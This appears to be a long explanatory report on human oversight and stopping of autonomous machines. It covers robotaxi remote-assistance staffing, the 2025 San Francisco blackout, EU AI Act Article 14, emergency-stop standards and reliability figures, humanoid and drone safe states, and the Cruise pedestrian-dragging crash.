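Suppose one operator supports 40 vehicles, each of which sends a help request every two hours on average. The operator then receives 20 requests an hour. If each takes three minutes to handle, they fill the whole hour, leaving no time for breaks or a difficult case.

In general, the share of an operator's time that requests take up is

*N* × *r* × *s*

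where *N* is the number of vehicles, *r* is the number of requests per vehicle per hour and *s* is the time per request in hours. For this fleet, 40 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 1, or 100%.

The operator would fall behind well before being busy 100% of the time, because requests arrive irregularly. With 20 vehicles, the operator would be busy half the time and requests would wait about a minute and a half on average. With 30 vehicles, the average wait would be about four minutes. If a waiting car blocks a lane, the permit should set a maximum wait, and the company can then work out how many staff it needs.

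Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43. Its cars may need help far less often than the 40 in this example, or for much less than three minutes each time. Outsiders cannot check this or learn much from the ratio of staff to vehicles, because all seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often their staff step in.

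The calculation also relies on the vehicles requesting help at different times. If all 40 requested it at once, the last would wait 117 minutes for the operator to start helping it.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog left some cars waiting and added to the congestion.

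Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the CPUC, which regulates robotaxi services in California. Some signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above usual and response times lengthened. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

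Waymo cautions that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The remaining stops, fewer than 4%, required someone to retrieve the car. That fits the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) count of at least 63 manual retrievals. The authority also reported that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it probably counted stops rather than cars, since the same car could stop more than once.

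As a result, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage, according to the authority's summary of a city hearing in March 2026. At the hearing, Waymo apologised but declined to give the ratio of remote staff to vehicles, although it had published worldwide totals two weeks earlier.

Even if all 70 assistants from the February figures had worked only on San Francisco, and each of the 829 cars had sent one request that took one minute, the last car would have waited more than ten minutes. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. A system that handles each request separately can release a car that another car is still blocking.

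The outage also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A disaster can therefore increase the need for remote help while weakening the connection that carries it. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. But the two are closely linked, because the rule that made the cars request confirmation was part of their software.

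Waymo has since set up an internal alarm for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. This shortens the queue without adding staff, but it removes some human checks in unusual conditions. Before accepting the change, a reviewer should ask how many of the 7,000 crossings depended on a human answer, and how often the assistants told a car not to go.

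### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has made human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include AI that performs a safety function in certain regulated products. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
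- guard against "automation bias", the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

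Article 14 covers most of the conditions that Boardman and McNeish describe, but it sets no maximum response time and no limit on how many machines one person may oversee. It requires oversight to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. In principle, a reviewer could use that wording to reject a stop button that works too late, but the company and the reviewer would have to agree on what "too late" means for that machine.

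The high-risk rules are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU postponed them from August 2026 and August 2027. Road vehicles and aircraft have their own safety laws, and Article 14 affects them only when the EU writes similar requirements into those laws. The 2026 changes also shift AI requirements for machinery towards the Machinery Regulation, so a robot maker needs to check which law contains its duties.

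### Tests a reviewer can run

A *timed takeover* tests whether the whole chain works. On a test site, the reviewer places a foam dummy in the machine's path without warning the supervisor, preferably after an uneventful hour. The reviewer records each of the five delays separately, because a slow network and a distracted supervisor need different fixes. The test should use ordinary staff on an ordinary shift, and the result should depend on the slowest responses as well as the average. If 60 takeovers in a row succeed, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the failure rate under those conditions is below about 5%.

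The reviewer should also test remote assistants' accuracy. Recorded scenes with known answers, such as a school bus with its signals on, can be added to the assistants' normal work. This would show how often they give a dangerous answer and whether they make more mistakes when the queue is long.

To test how the robot handles a *lost link*, the reviewer cuts the connection at difficult moments, such as when the grocery robot is halfway across a road. The robot should reach a safe state without help. Several companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars are often designed to pull over if they cannot reach an assistant in time. This test would check whether the cars can do so in heavy traffic.

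A partial failure can be harder to notice than a complete one. If the video freezes but the controls still work, a remote driver may steer by a picture that is several seconds old. The screen should show how old the image is, and the machine should reject commands that arrive too late.

To test *simultaneous requests*, the company has the whole fleet request help within the same minute, using simulated vehicles if necessary. The reviewer measures the longest wait and checks on a map which roads the waiting vehicles would block. The company should then repeat the test with a weaker mobile network and some staff absent.

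Regulators can use the results to set a limit in the permit. In San Francisco, almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service. A permit could require the company to stop accepting new trips once any car blocking traffic has waited two minutes for an answer.

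## How does an emergency stop work on a machine that is safe without power?

Suspending a fleet can take minutes, but a factory robot must stop within about a second if a worker is in its path. A fast stop is easiest to arrange on a machine that endangers nobody once its motors lose power, such as a robot arm bolted to the floor. Electricity holds the brakes on the arm's joints open against springs. If the power goes off, the springs close the brakes and the arm stays where it is.

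### From the button to a standstill

Engineers divide a stop circuit into three stages: detection, evaluation and reaction. When a robot arm carrying a car door swings towards someone and a colleague presses the emergency stop button, the signal passes through all three stages.

*Detection* happens inside the button, which has two switches with separate wires. Current flows through both wires until someone presses the button. A broken wire also interrupts the current, so it stops the arm instead of leaving the button useless.

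A safety controller, a computer that constantly checks itself for faults, performs the *evaluation*. It reads both wires and stops the arm if either loses current. Phoenix Contact, which makes such controllers, tells engineers to give the stop command priority over all others and to process it in every program cycle.

*Reaction* means cutting the power. The controller opens two contactors, heavy-duty switches in the motors' supply, and the brakes then close. The contactors are wired in series, so either can cut the power alone.

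The electronics account for little of the time a heavy arm takes to stop. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui et al., 2026) gives a timing budget for a light curtain, a row of beams that triggers a protective stop when someone breaks one. The curtain takes 11 milliseconds, its input module up to 10 and the safety controller up to 40, for a total of up to 61 milliseconds.

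Even on a fixed arm, the emergency stop circuit should not switch off everything. If the arm holds a car door with an electromagnet, cutting the magnet's power could drop the door on someone's feet. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, notes that magnetic holding devices and brakes may have to keep working.

### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop.

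| Category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | The arm's brakes close and hold it |
| 1 | The motors slow the machine under control, then the power goes off | A motor brakes a heavy saw blade in 3 seconds |
| 2 | The motors slow the machine and stay powered | An arm holds its position while a worker loads a part |

A Category 0 stop relies on the fewest parts, but it isn't always the quickest. Without power, the saw blade might coast for 40 seconds. A Category 1 stop halts it sooner but needs working motor controls, so designers can add a timer that cuts the power after, say, 4 seconds, even if the blade is still turning.

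An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. A category 2 stop leaves the motors powered, so a control fault could move the arm while someone reaches in to free a trapped colleague. That fault may be why somebody pressed the button. Category 2 is useful for routine pauses, during which the European Union requires the machine to monitor and maintain the stop.

### What ISO 13850 requires

Under ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (ISO, 2015), a single human action must be enough to trigger the stop. The stop must be available at all times and override every other command in every operating mode. It must not disable other protection, such as a mechanism for releasing a trapped person.

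The stop stays in force, and blocks any start command, until someone resets it by hand. Releasing the button only permits a restart, which requires a separate start command because the person releasing the button may not see a colleague behind the arm. The machine's instructions must also tell staff to inspect the machine before resetting the stop.

Nobody should have to think through the consequences before pressing an emergency stop button, so the designer has to do that in advance. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* describes two buttons for the company's legged robot. The one on its back makes the joints resist movement, and the one on the control screen cuts power to all the motors. Each may suit a different emergency, but the design falls short because an operator loses time choosing between them.

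A similar problem arises when several machines stand close together. An emergency stop button should normally stop the whole machine. On a long production line, where stopping everything could create new dangers, ISO lets each button cover one section, as long as people at the button can tell which section it stops.

Like the EU's rules, ISO 13850 treats the emergency stop only as a supplement to other safeguards. If a worker takes 1.5 seconds to hit the button, an arm moving at 1 metre a second travels 1.5 metres before the stop signal is sent. A light curtain would send that signal about a hundredth of a second after someone crossed it. The button is also not enough to protect a technician who climbs in to make repairs, because a colleague could release it and start the arm. The technician should switch off the supply and lock the switch.

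### How engineers measure reliability

A dangerous failure is one that leaves the machine running when it should stop. For example, a surge of current can weld a contactor's contacts together.

A second contactor provides redundancy, but one surge can weld both shut. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being welded shut, and the failures were independent, the chance that both were welded would be one in a million. If instead a tenth of failures affect both, the chance is about 1 in 10,000, and the second contactor reduces the risk only tenfold. Engineers therefore also look for causes that could disable both contactors together, such as heat or a shared supply.

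Redundancy also needs fault detection. If one contactor welds shut, the other still stops the arm, so nobody notices the loss of the backup. After each stop, the controller should check that both contactors opened and block a restart if one did not. This check works only when the contactors switch, so a circuit that rarely operates needs regular tests.

Engineers calculate the probability of a dangerous failure per hour from the parts' failure data, the redundancy and the quality of the checks. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related controls, converts this probability into a performance level (PL).

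| Performance level | Average hours per dangerous failure |
|---|---|
| a | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| b | 100,000 to about 330,000 |
| c | About 330,000 to 1 million |
| d | 1 million to 10 million |
| e | More than 10 million |

Ding and colleagues quote the figures for an emergency stop circuit that Siemens publishes as an example for engineers.

| Part of the circuit | Probability of dangerous failure per hour |
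|---|---|
| Detection (the button) | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation (the controller and its input and output modules) | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction (two monitored contactors) | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | About 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ |

The engineers add the three figures because a failure in any part can make the whole stop fail. The total is roughly one dangerous failure in 136 million hours, well within level e. A company with 1,000 such arms, each working 6,000 hours a year, could expect one such failure about every 23 years.

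The figure of one dangerous failure in 136 million hours was calculated rather than observed. By the rule of three, confirming it through operation alone would take about 408 million hours without a dangerous failure. The result also depends on the method. Under IEC 62061, a parallel standard, the same circuit has a calculated rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 81 million hours. That still meets the threshold for level e, but the reviewer should treat both numbers as estimates.

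### What the failure rate leaves out

Even if a dangerous failure went unnoticed for a whole year, the chance that the Siemens circuit had failed by the end would be only about 1 in 15,500. If workers could not reach the button in 1 emergency out of 100, its position would be a far bigger problem than the circuit. Adding a second button might then reduce the risk, while better contactors would make almost no difference.

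The calculation also assumes that the installer wired the button to the right machine. It doesn't cover worn brakes, which can let the arm travel too far even when the circuit works. Ding and colleagues add that the figures apply to the parts in the Siemens example, so anyone using different parts has to recalculate them.

### How far away a safeguard has to be

A protective stop works only if the machine comes to rest before a person reaches it. ISO 13855 sets the minimum distance between the safeguard and the danger. Its older formula, which Ding and colleagues use, is

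*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*

where *S* is the distance, *K* is the person's approach speed, *T* is the total time from detection to standstill, and *C* allows for how far a hand can reach through the safeguard before it reacts.

An arm behind a light curtain takes 0.5 seconds to stop. At the standard walking speed of 1,600 millimetres a second, a person covers 800 millimetres in that time. For a curtain that detects objects 30 millimetres wide, *C* is 8 × (30 − 14), or 128 millimetres. The curtain must therefore be at least 928 millimetres from the danger. Each extra tenth of a second adds 160 millimetres, so if worn brakes lengthened the stop to 0.7 seconds, the curtain would have to be at least 1,248 millimetres away.

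The standard also gives a hand speed of 2,000 millimetres a second, which would make the distance 1,128 millimetres. But Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* explains that the designer may use walking speed instead when the hand speed gives more than 500 millimetres, as long as the final distance is at least 500 millimetres.

The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), replaces *C* with a reaching distance and a supplement for factors such as measurement error and brake wear. *3D detection zone* (2026), from the German accident insurers' association DGUV, gives an example in which a camera system above a robot detects people. If the stopping time is 0.5 seconds instead of the example's 0.3, a system that detects objects 55 millimetres wide needs a distance of 1,293 millimetres. One that detects only objects of 70 millimetres or more needs 1,770,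 because it could miss an outstretched arm.

A reviewer in Europe may see calculations under either edition. According to IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for safeguards*, a lawsuit over free access to standards was still keeping the new edition off the EU's official list in August 2026. Manufacturers can use standards on that list to show that they comply with the law.

Both calculations use walking speed. In a DGUV virtual-reality study, 20 people working beside a simulated robot moved at speeds consistent with the standard figure. But the ISO standard excludes running, jumping and falling, and covers only people aged 14 and over. Someone running at 4 metres a second would cover 2 metres in the half-second the arm takes to stop. The formula is therefore a poor guide for places where young children may run, such as the pavement outside a primary school.

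If the machine is moving too, the distance must include its own travel, as the warehouse robot's 4.2 metres did. That figure did not allow for an outstretched arm. If the robot's scanner could not detect arms, adding DGUV's 850 millimetres would bring the total to about 5 metres, which is the scanner's entire range and leaves no margin for measurement error.

### Wireless stops on mobile machines

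A warehouse robot can carry a stop button on its body, but someone might have to chase the robot to press it. A wireless button avoids this, as long as a lost signal also stops the robot. The handset sends messages several times a second, and the robot stops if they stop arriving. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2017), the standard for wireless machine controls, calls this a passive stop. A flat battery, radio interference or an operator walking out of range can cause one.

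The longest permitted gap is half a second, according to FME (2024), a Dutch technology industry association. In that time, the warehouse robot would travel 0.75 metres, then need another 1.1 metres to brake. FME allows a controlled stop after a lost signal, which makes sense for a robot carrying a tall stack of crates.

When the signal returns, the robot must stay still until someone deliberately starts it. Otherwise, an operator who was still pushing the joystick forward would set it moving without warning. IEC's standard requires an action such as releasing the control and pressing it again.

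Another danger is that the machine accepts a garbled message. The standard requires this to happen in fewer than 1 in 100 million messages, even over a poor radio link. At ten messages a second, that could still allow one error about every 2,800 hours. For safety functions, the standard therefore also limits the hourly rate of undetected errors to 1% of the function's allowed failure rate.

A disconnected wireless button can also look exactly like a working one. IEC's *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2026) includes requirements for illuminated buttons that change colour to show whether they are active.

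A remote button cannot be an autonomous robot's main protection, because the EU's Machinery Regulation requires the robot's own control system to perform its safety functions, even when a distant supervisor gives the orders. The regulation's general rules on stopping, including those on emergency stop buttons, do not apply to the driving of mobile machines, which has separate rules. A town council should therefore check whether a grocery robot has a button that passers-by can use, and require one in the permit if necessary.

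### Why staff disable stops

A shorter limit on lost signals stops the robot sooner but causes more false stops. The table assumes that the handset sends ten messages a second and that 1% of them go missing at random.

| Silence before the robot stops | Distance travelled in that time | Expected false stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds (two messages) | 0.3 metres | Three or four an hour |
| 0.3 seconds (three messages) | 0.45 metres | One every 28 hours |
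| 0.5 seconds (five messages) | 0.75 metres | One every 280,000 hours |

Real losses tend to come in bursts. If a steel rack blocks the signal for a full second, the robot will stop under all three settings, and another antenna would help more than a longer limit.

The performance level does not reflect this problem because it measures only dangerous failures, and a robot that stops for no reason has failed safely. Even a level e circuit could therefore stop a machine needlessly ten times a day.

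If a robot stopped falsely three or four times an hour and each inspection and restart took two minutes, staff would lose about seven minutes of every hour. Someone under pressure to meet a target may then bridge a contact or cover a sensor. DGUV warns that unwanted stops give people a reason to tamper with protection. Bypassing a light curtain for one hour in every 100 would remove far more protection than the failures in the Siemens calculation.

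The EU requires protective devices that are not easy to bypass. IBF Solutions reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 14119, which covers the switches on safety gates, adds guidance on preventing bypassing. But people still have a reason to bypass these devices if the false stops continue.

Better detection zones can remove some of that reason. In the DGUV study, people strayed into a box-shaped zone more often than a spherical one, especially at the box's edges when the floor had no markings. They also strayed less when they were warned before reaching the stop zone. A zone that follows the robot's real reach, with a warning area around it, should cause fewer interruptions without letting people get closer to the danger.

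### What to inspect and measure on site

Most of these checks need only a stopwatch and a tape measure, though a qualified electrician should create the wiring fault.

| Check | Method | Reason to reject |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Walk to the nearest button from every place where people work | The route passes the moving machine |
| Recognition | Ask a newcomer to point to the button, which should be red on yellow | The newcomer hesitates |
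| Coverage | Press each button in every operating mode | A nearby machine that could hurt someone keeps moving |
| Stopping time | Time ten stops at full speed with the heaviest load, and use the longest | The safeguard is too close for that time |
| Restart | Release the button without giving a start command | Anything moves |
| Single fault | Disconnect one of the button's two wires | The machine keeps running, or restarts before the repair |
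| Wireless link | Remove the handset's battery, then replace it | The robot exceeds its time limit, or moves when the signal returns |
| Gap below the detection zone | Measure up from the floor | The gap exceeds 200 millimetres and no risk assessment justifies it |

The gap below a detection zone matters because people can crawl through it. DGUV asked 43 schoolchildren aged 14 and over to crawl under an invisible detection zone. Forty-one succeeded when the zone was at a height of 300 millimetres, which the previous edition of ISO 13855 allowed, but only one succeeded at 200 millimetres.

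Staff may remove a bypass before an announced inspection, so the reviewer should also read the machine's log and talk to the night shift. Frequent stops with nobody nearby suggest a badly placed sensor or a weak radio link. If the stops suddenly cease with no record of a repair, the reviewer should check whether someone has disabled the sensor.

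## What should happen when cutting the power is itself dangerous?

Most of those checks are designed for machines that, like the robot arm, are harmless once their motors lose power. Without power, a walking humanoid falls over, a drone in flight drops, and a car on a busy road becomes an obstacle. These machines need working motors, sensors and software to reach a safe state, but a fault in one of those may be the reason for the stop.

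*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) gives the average humanoid's height as 163 centimetres and its weight as 66 kilograms. If a humanoid of that size toppled like a rigid pole, it would release about 530 joules, and its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres a second. It could also trap a small child or an elderly person under it. Brakes like the arm's would not prevent the fall, because a humanoid that locks its joints with one foot in the air still topples.

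### A Unitree G1 behind a light curtain

Machine safety standards mostly cover *fail-passive* equipment, which becomes safe when it loses power. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call the lack of any certified way to stop a balancing robot the *fail-passive gap*. In their August 2026 study, they surrounded a humanoid with conventional safety equipment to find exactly where certification fails.

The robot, a Unitree G1, carried a small cube between two workstations in a 3-metre by 1.5-metre cell. A conveyor enclosed most of the cell, and a light curtain guarded the open side. If someone crossed the curtain or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent the robot a radio message. Software on the robot then signalled its walking program to bring it to a balanced standstill.

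Engineers can calculate the reliability of this chain up to the point where the message leaves the controller. After that, the humanoid's cell relies on a radio link and the robot's own software, whereas the Siemens emergency stop circuit described earlier uses two contactors to cut the power. Nobody has established how often the balancing software fails, and the robot's onboard computer is not safety-rated. The complete stop therefore has no performance level, however good the curtain and controller are.

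| Step | Longest time |
|---|---|
| The light curtain, input module and safety controller respond | 61 milliseconds |
| The radio message reaches the robot | 39 milliseconds |
| The robot's software receives it | 20 milliseconds |
| The robot reaches a balanced standstill | 1,000 milliseconds |
| Total | About 1.1 seconds |

The robot's own stopping takes up almost nine-tenths of the total. The 39 milliseconds is the longest radio delay measured in the study, but the system allows up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the link as lost. A reviewer should use the worst case at that limit, which is about 1.27 seconds.

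Ding and colleagues also cut communication in four ways: they switched off the wireless access point, disconnected its antenna, unplugged its cable and stopped the safety controller. They tried each method three times. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds without falling.

This is encouraging, but 12 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22%, at the 95% confidence level used earlier. The test plan includes people crossing the curtain while the robot walks, picks up the cube or puts it down, but the study gives no results for these cases. Ding and colleagues left the full stopping-distance measurements, the rate of false stops and the effect of lost radio messages to later work.

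### The cell is too small for the formula

With the walking speed and light curtain from the previous section's example, the separation formula gives

*S* = 1,600 × 1.1 + 128 = 1,888 millimetres

The robot would have to stay about 1.9 metres behind the curtain, or almost 2.2 metres if the stop took 1.27 seconds. If the curtain is on one of the cell's long sides, every point inside is within 1.5 metres of it, so the robot would have to stand at least 0.4 metres outside the cell. If the curtain is on a short side, the robot could use only the 1.1 metres of the cell farthest from it.

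Even this is optimistic, because the robot may be walking towards the curtain. At half a metre a second, that could add up to 0.55 metres to the distance needed. Ding and colleagues therefore restrict the robot's speed and the points it may walk to, but they do not treat the resulting distance as certified. The formula also has no term for a fall. A G1 is about 1.3 metres tall, so if it fell towards the curtain, it could hit someone more than a metre from its feet.

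The obvious remedy is a quicker stop, but for a walking robot that can be more dangerous.

### Why a sudden halt can cause a fall

When both feet are on the ground, a humanoid has a wide base and can slow down quickly. With one foot in the air, it usually has to finish the step first. In a common simplified model, the robot can come to rest only if it puts a foot at its *capture point*, which lies ahead of its centre of mass by

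*d* = *v* × √(*h*/*g*)

where *v* is its forward speed, *h* is the height of its centre of mass and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For a robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres up, walking at 1 metre a second, the distance is about 30 centimetres. That is beyond the toes of the foot it is standing on, so if it freezes, it falls forwards. At 0.3 metres a second, the distance is 9 centimetres, which may still be within the length of the foot.

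A lower speed limit helps a humanoid more than a wheeled robot because it also leaves fewer moments when a stop could cause a fall. The stopping time in the separation formula has to come from the worst moment in the step, because an average over many stops would put the light curtain too close to the robot.

### Predicting whether a stop will work

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained software to estimate, at each moment, whether a G1 could still stop safely. A safe stop meant reaching an upright stance with both feet on the ground and the arms in a default position, without falling or hitting anything on the way.

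To obtain training examples, the researchers recorded 40 runs in which the robot picked up, carried and put down an object. They then recreated moments from these runs in a simulator, triggered a stop at each one and noted whether the stop succeeded. They took more examples from situations in which the software tended to be wrong. In a simulated comparison, this sampling gave almost the same accuracy with about 40% less data.

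In five new runs with the real robot, the monitor recognised 94.1% of the moments when a stop would fail and 70.0% of those when it would succeed. In the training data, stops failed at about 35% of moments. At that rate, a stop would fail at 350 of every 1,000 moments in use, and the monitor would miss about 21 of them. It would also raise about 195 false alarms, so a robot that halted at every alarm would get very little work done.

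Most failed stops in the simulator were collisions, not falls. The risk rose when the robot was picking something up or putting it down, because the stopping program moved the arms to their default position without accounting for the surroundings. A robot leaning over a conveyor could hit the conveyor or a worker's hand during an emergency stop.

In simulation, the monitor also missed more unsafe moments when the floor had more grip, detecting 74.7% of them compared with 88.8% normally. On such a floor, the feet stop abruptly while the body keeps moving, and the robot tips over. A permit for a humanoid should therefore list the floor surfaces on which the robot has stopped successfully.

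Sun and colleagues argue that a cautious setting of their monitor, which caught over 99% of unsafe moments in simulation, meets safety integrity level (SIL) 2 on the scale that IEC 62061 uses in place of performance levels. This is hard to accept because SIL 2 for machinery means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, and a percentage of correct predictions can't be converted into an hourly rate without knowing how often unsafe moments occur. On the real robot, the monitor missed about one unsafe moment in 17. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, conclude that such software can reduce the risk but cannot by itself supply the evidence for certification.

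### Lowering the robot before the power goes off

A robot that stays standing after a stop still depends on its motors and software. If it sits or lies down first, it can lose power without falling. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes two stop settings for the company's four-legged robot, Spot. One cuts power to the motors at once. With the other, the robot tries to stop, sits down and then cuts the power. The company's *Robot Services* page warns that a sudden cut makes the robot drop and recommends the second setting where possible.

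Sitting down also helps a robot meet the requirement that an emergency stop end with the power off. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the G1's stop to category 1, but while the robot stands with its motors on, the stop looks more like category 2. It would fit category 1 much better if the robot sat down and then switched off.

AgiBot's *Shutdown Guide* for its X2 humanoid tells users to hold the robot by its rear handle or secure its back against a chair before switching to "zero-torque" mode, in which the motors stop holding it up. In an emergency, the guide tells them to switch straight to that mode. If someone presses the button from across the room, the robot could fall on the person they were trying to protect.

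According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, an early version of the company's humanoid, Digit, had an external safety controller and would fall if communication with the controller failed. Agility later put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which also works when the link is lost. The Robot Report's *Agility Robotics shows off latest advances for Digit humanoid* (2025) lists the controller's safety functions at performance level d. That rating does not cover the walking software that has to carry out the stop, and Agility still kept Digit behind barriers.

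In September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, a robot designed to work near people without barriers. It can stop or sit down when someone comes close, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Agility's robots have worked more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites, but the earlier Digits had to work behind barriers, so their hours are weak evidence of how a Digit behaves when a person walks up to it.

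A robot needs time and space to lower itself, and it may have nowhere to sit if it is on a staircase or someone is beneath it. If it has already lost its balance, it can only try to fall less hard. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a G1 robot to recognise an unavoidable fall and change its posture before impact. This reduced the peak contact force by 68.3% compared with an unprotected fall.

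They aimed to protect expensive hardware. In training, a blow to the robot's head or hands counted 2,000 times as much as one to its torso or thighs, so the software learned to make the robot land on its sturdiest parts. Those might be the most dangerous parts for a bystander to be under. The researchers also used only the last 100 milliseconds before impact as clear examples of falling. A person walking away with that much warning would cover just 16 centimetres.

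### The standard for balancing robots is still a draft

At the 2025 Automate trade show, Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, said that no humanoid was yet "cooperatively safe", meaning able to share a space with people without touching the same objects (Tech Briefs, 2025). She added that existing standards did not cover humanoid safety.

ISO 25785-1 is intended to fill this gap. It covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. ISO lists it as a committee draft under consultation, so its requirements could still change. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*. On that timetable, ISO would publish the standard around mid-2028, about 18 months after the EU's Machinery Regulation starts to apply.

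The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it will not specify what a humanoid should do in a shop or a home. It also covers only the robot itself. A second part will cover how companies install robots for particular jobs, where the size of the cell and the position of the curtain matter.

### Where a drone's energy ends up

A drone has much farther to fall. Suppose the parcel drone from the SORA example weighs 10 kilograms. At 60 metres up and 20 metres a second, its energy is

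*mgh* + ½*mv*² = 10 × 9.8 × 60 + ½ × 10 × 20² = 7,880 joules

where *m* is its mass and *h* is its height. If the motors stop, air resistance will absorb some of this, and the rest will go into whatever the drone hits. That could be up to 15 times the energy of the falling humanoid.

| Response | Where the energy ends up | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | In the drone, which is still 60 metres up | Motors, battery and position sensors |
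| Return to base | In the drone until it lands | The same parts, for longer, and a safe route |
| Land below | Mostly in the air, with about 5 joules left at a landing speed of 1 metre a second | Motors, and a way to find clear ground |
| Parachute | Mostly in the air, with about 445 joules left in the strongest permitted wind | The parachute, and enough height for it to open |
| Flight termination, by cutting the motors | Mostly in whatever the drone hits | Only the cut-off |

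Hovering suits a short problem, such as a lost radio signal that may return in a few seconds. It can only be temporary, because the drone will fall from its full height if the battery runs out. Returning to base suits a longer loss of signal, but not a failing motor, because the drone would have to fly over more people. Landing directly below leaves the drone with the least energy to cause harm, but it must be able to tell a lawn from a playground.

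The parachute lowers the drone at 5 metres a second, which gives it 125 joules of kinetic energy at impact. Sideways drift in a wind of 8 metres a second adds 320 joules, so halving the wind limit would reduce the total from 445 joules to 205. A parachute still doesn't make the impact harmless, and it is useless near the ground, because this one takes a second to open and a drone whose motors failed 4 metres up would land in 0.9 seconds.

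Flight termination leaves the drone with the most energy, but it needs the fewest working parts. If a drone stops obeying commands and heads for a crowded stadium, bringing it down in an empty field may be the least bad option. The cut-off should be independent of the flight computer, since a fault in that computer may be the reason for using it. An operator has to decide in advance where to use it, because the drone covers 100 metres of ground every 5 seconds.

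### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

When a car cannot continue its trip, engineers call the safest stable state it can reach the *minimal risk condition*. The car might stop on the hard shoulder of a motorway or in a parking space. If it can no longer steer, it might have to stop in its lane. The software usually has to choose between stopping at once and moving somewhere safer.

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, made the wrong choice. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's January 2024 report includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

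A car with a human driver had hit a woman crossing the road and thrown her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath. It then started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph before it stopped. She survived with serious injuries.

The inquiry found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was designed to pull out of traffic. That would be sensible if two cars had scraped each other. One of the car's cameras had the woman's legs in view, but the software did not keep track of them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

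The car had already stopped when it made this mistake. Its software prioritized moving out of the traffic lane, although checking whether anyone was under the car was more urgent. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they responded to such collisions.

Staying stopped can also be the wrong choice. Suppose that when a car stays stopped on a city street after a collision, another vehicle injures someone in 1 out of 10,000 cases. If that injury is as serious as the harm from moving the car with someone underneath, the car should pull over only when the chance that someone is there is below 1 in 10,000. On a motorway at night, where the risk of staying might be 1 in 100, the threshold would rise to 1 in 100. Software that has just misjudged a collision can't be relied on to estimate that chance, so on a slow street the car should stay still by default until someone has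 checked underneath.

### A safe state for each phase

An application that names one safe state for the whole journey is probably incomplete. A reviewer should ask the manufacturer to divide the machine's work into phases, name the safe state for each and demonstrate how the machine reaches it.

| Phase | Safe state | Test of the route to it |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking | Seated, with the power off | Trigger stops throughout the step, at top speed and with the heaviest load |
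| Humanoid reaching over a conveyor | Arms still, then clear of the conveyor, then seated | Put a foam arm where a colleague's might be |
| Drone just after take-off | On the ground at the launch site | Cut the radio link below the height at which the parachute works |
| Drone cruising over houses | On the ground at a reserved landing site, or under a parachute if control fails | Disable one motor over a test range in the strongest permitted wind |
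| Car on a city street after a collision | Stationary, with the brakes on | Put a dummy under the car and check that it stays still |
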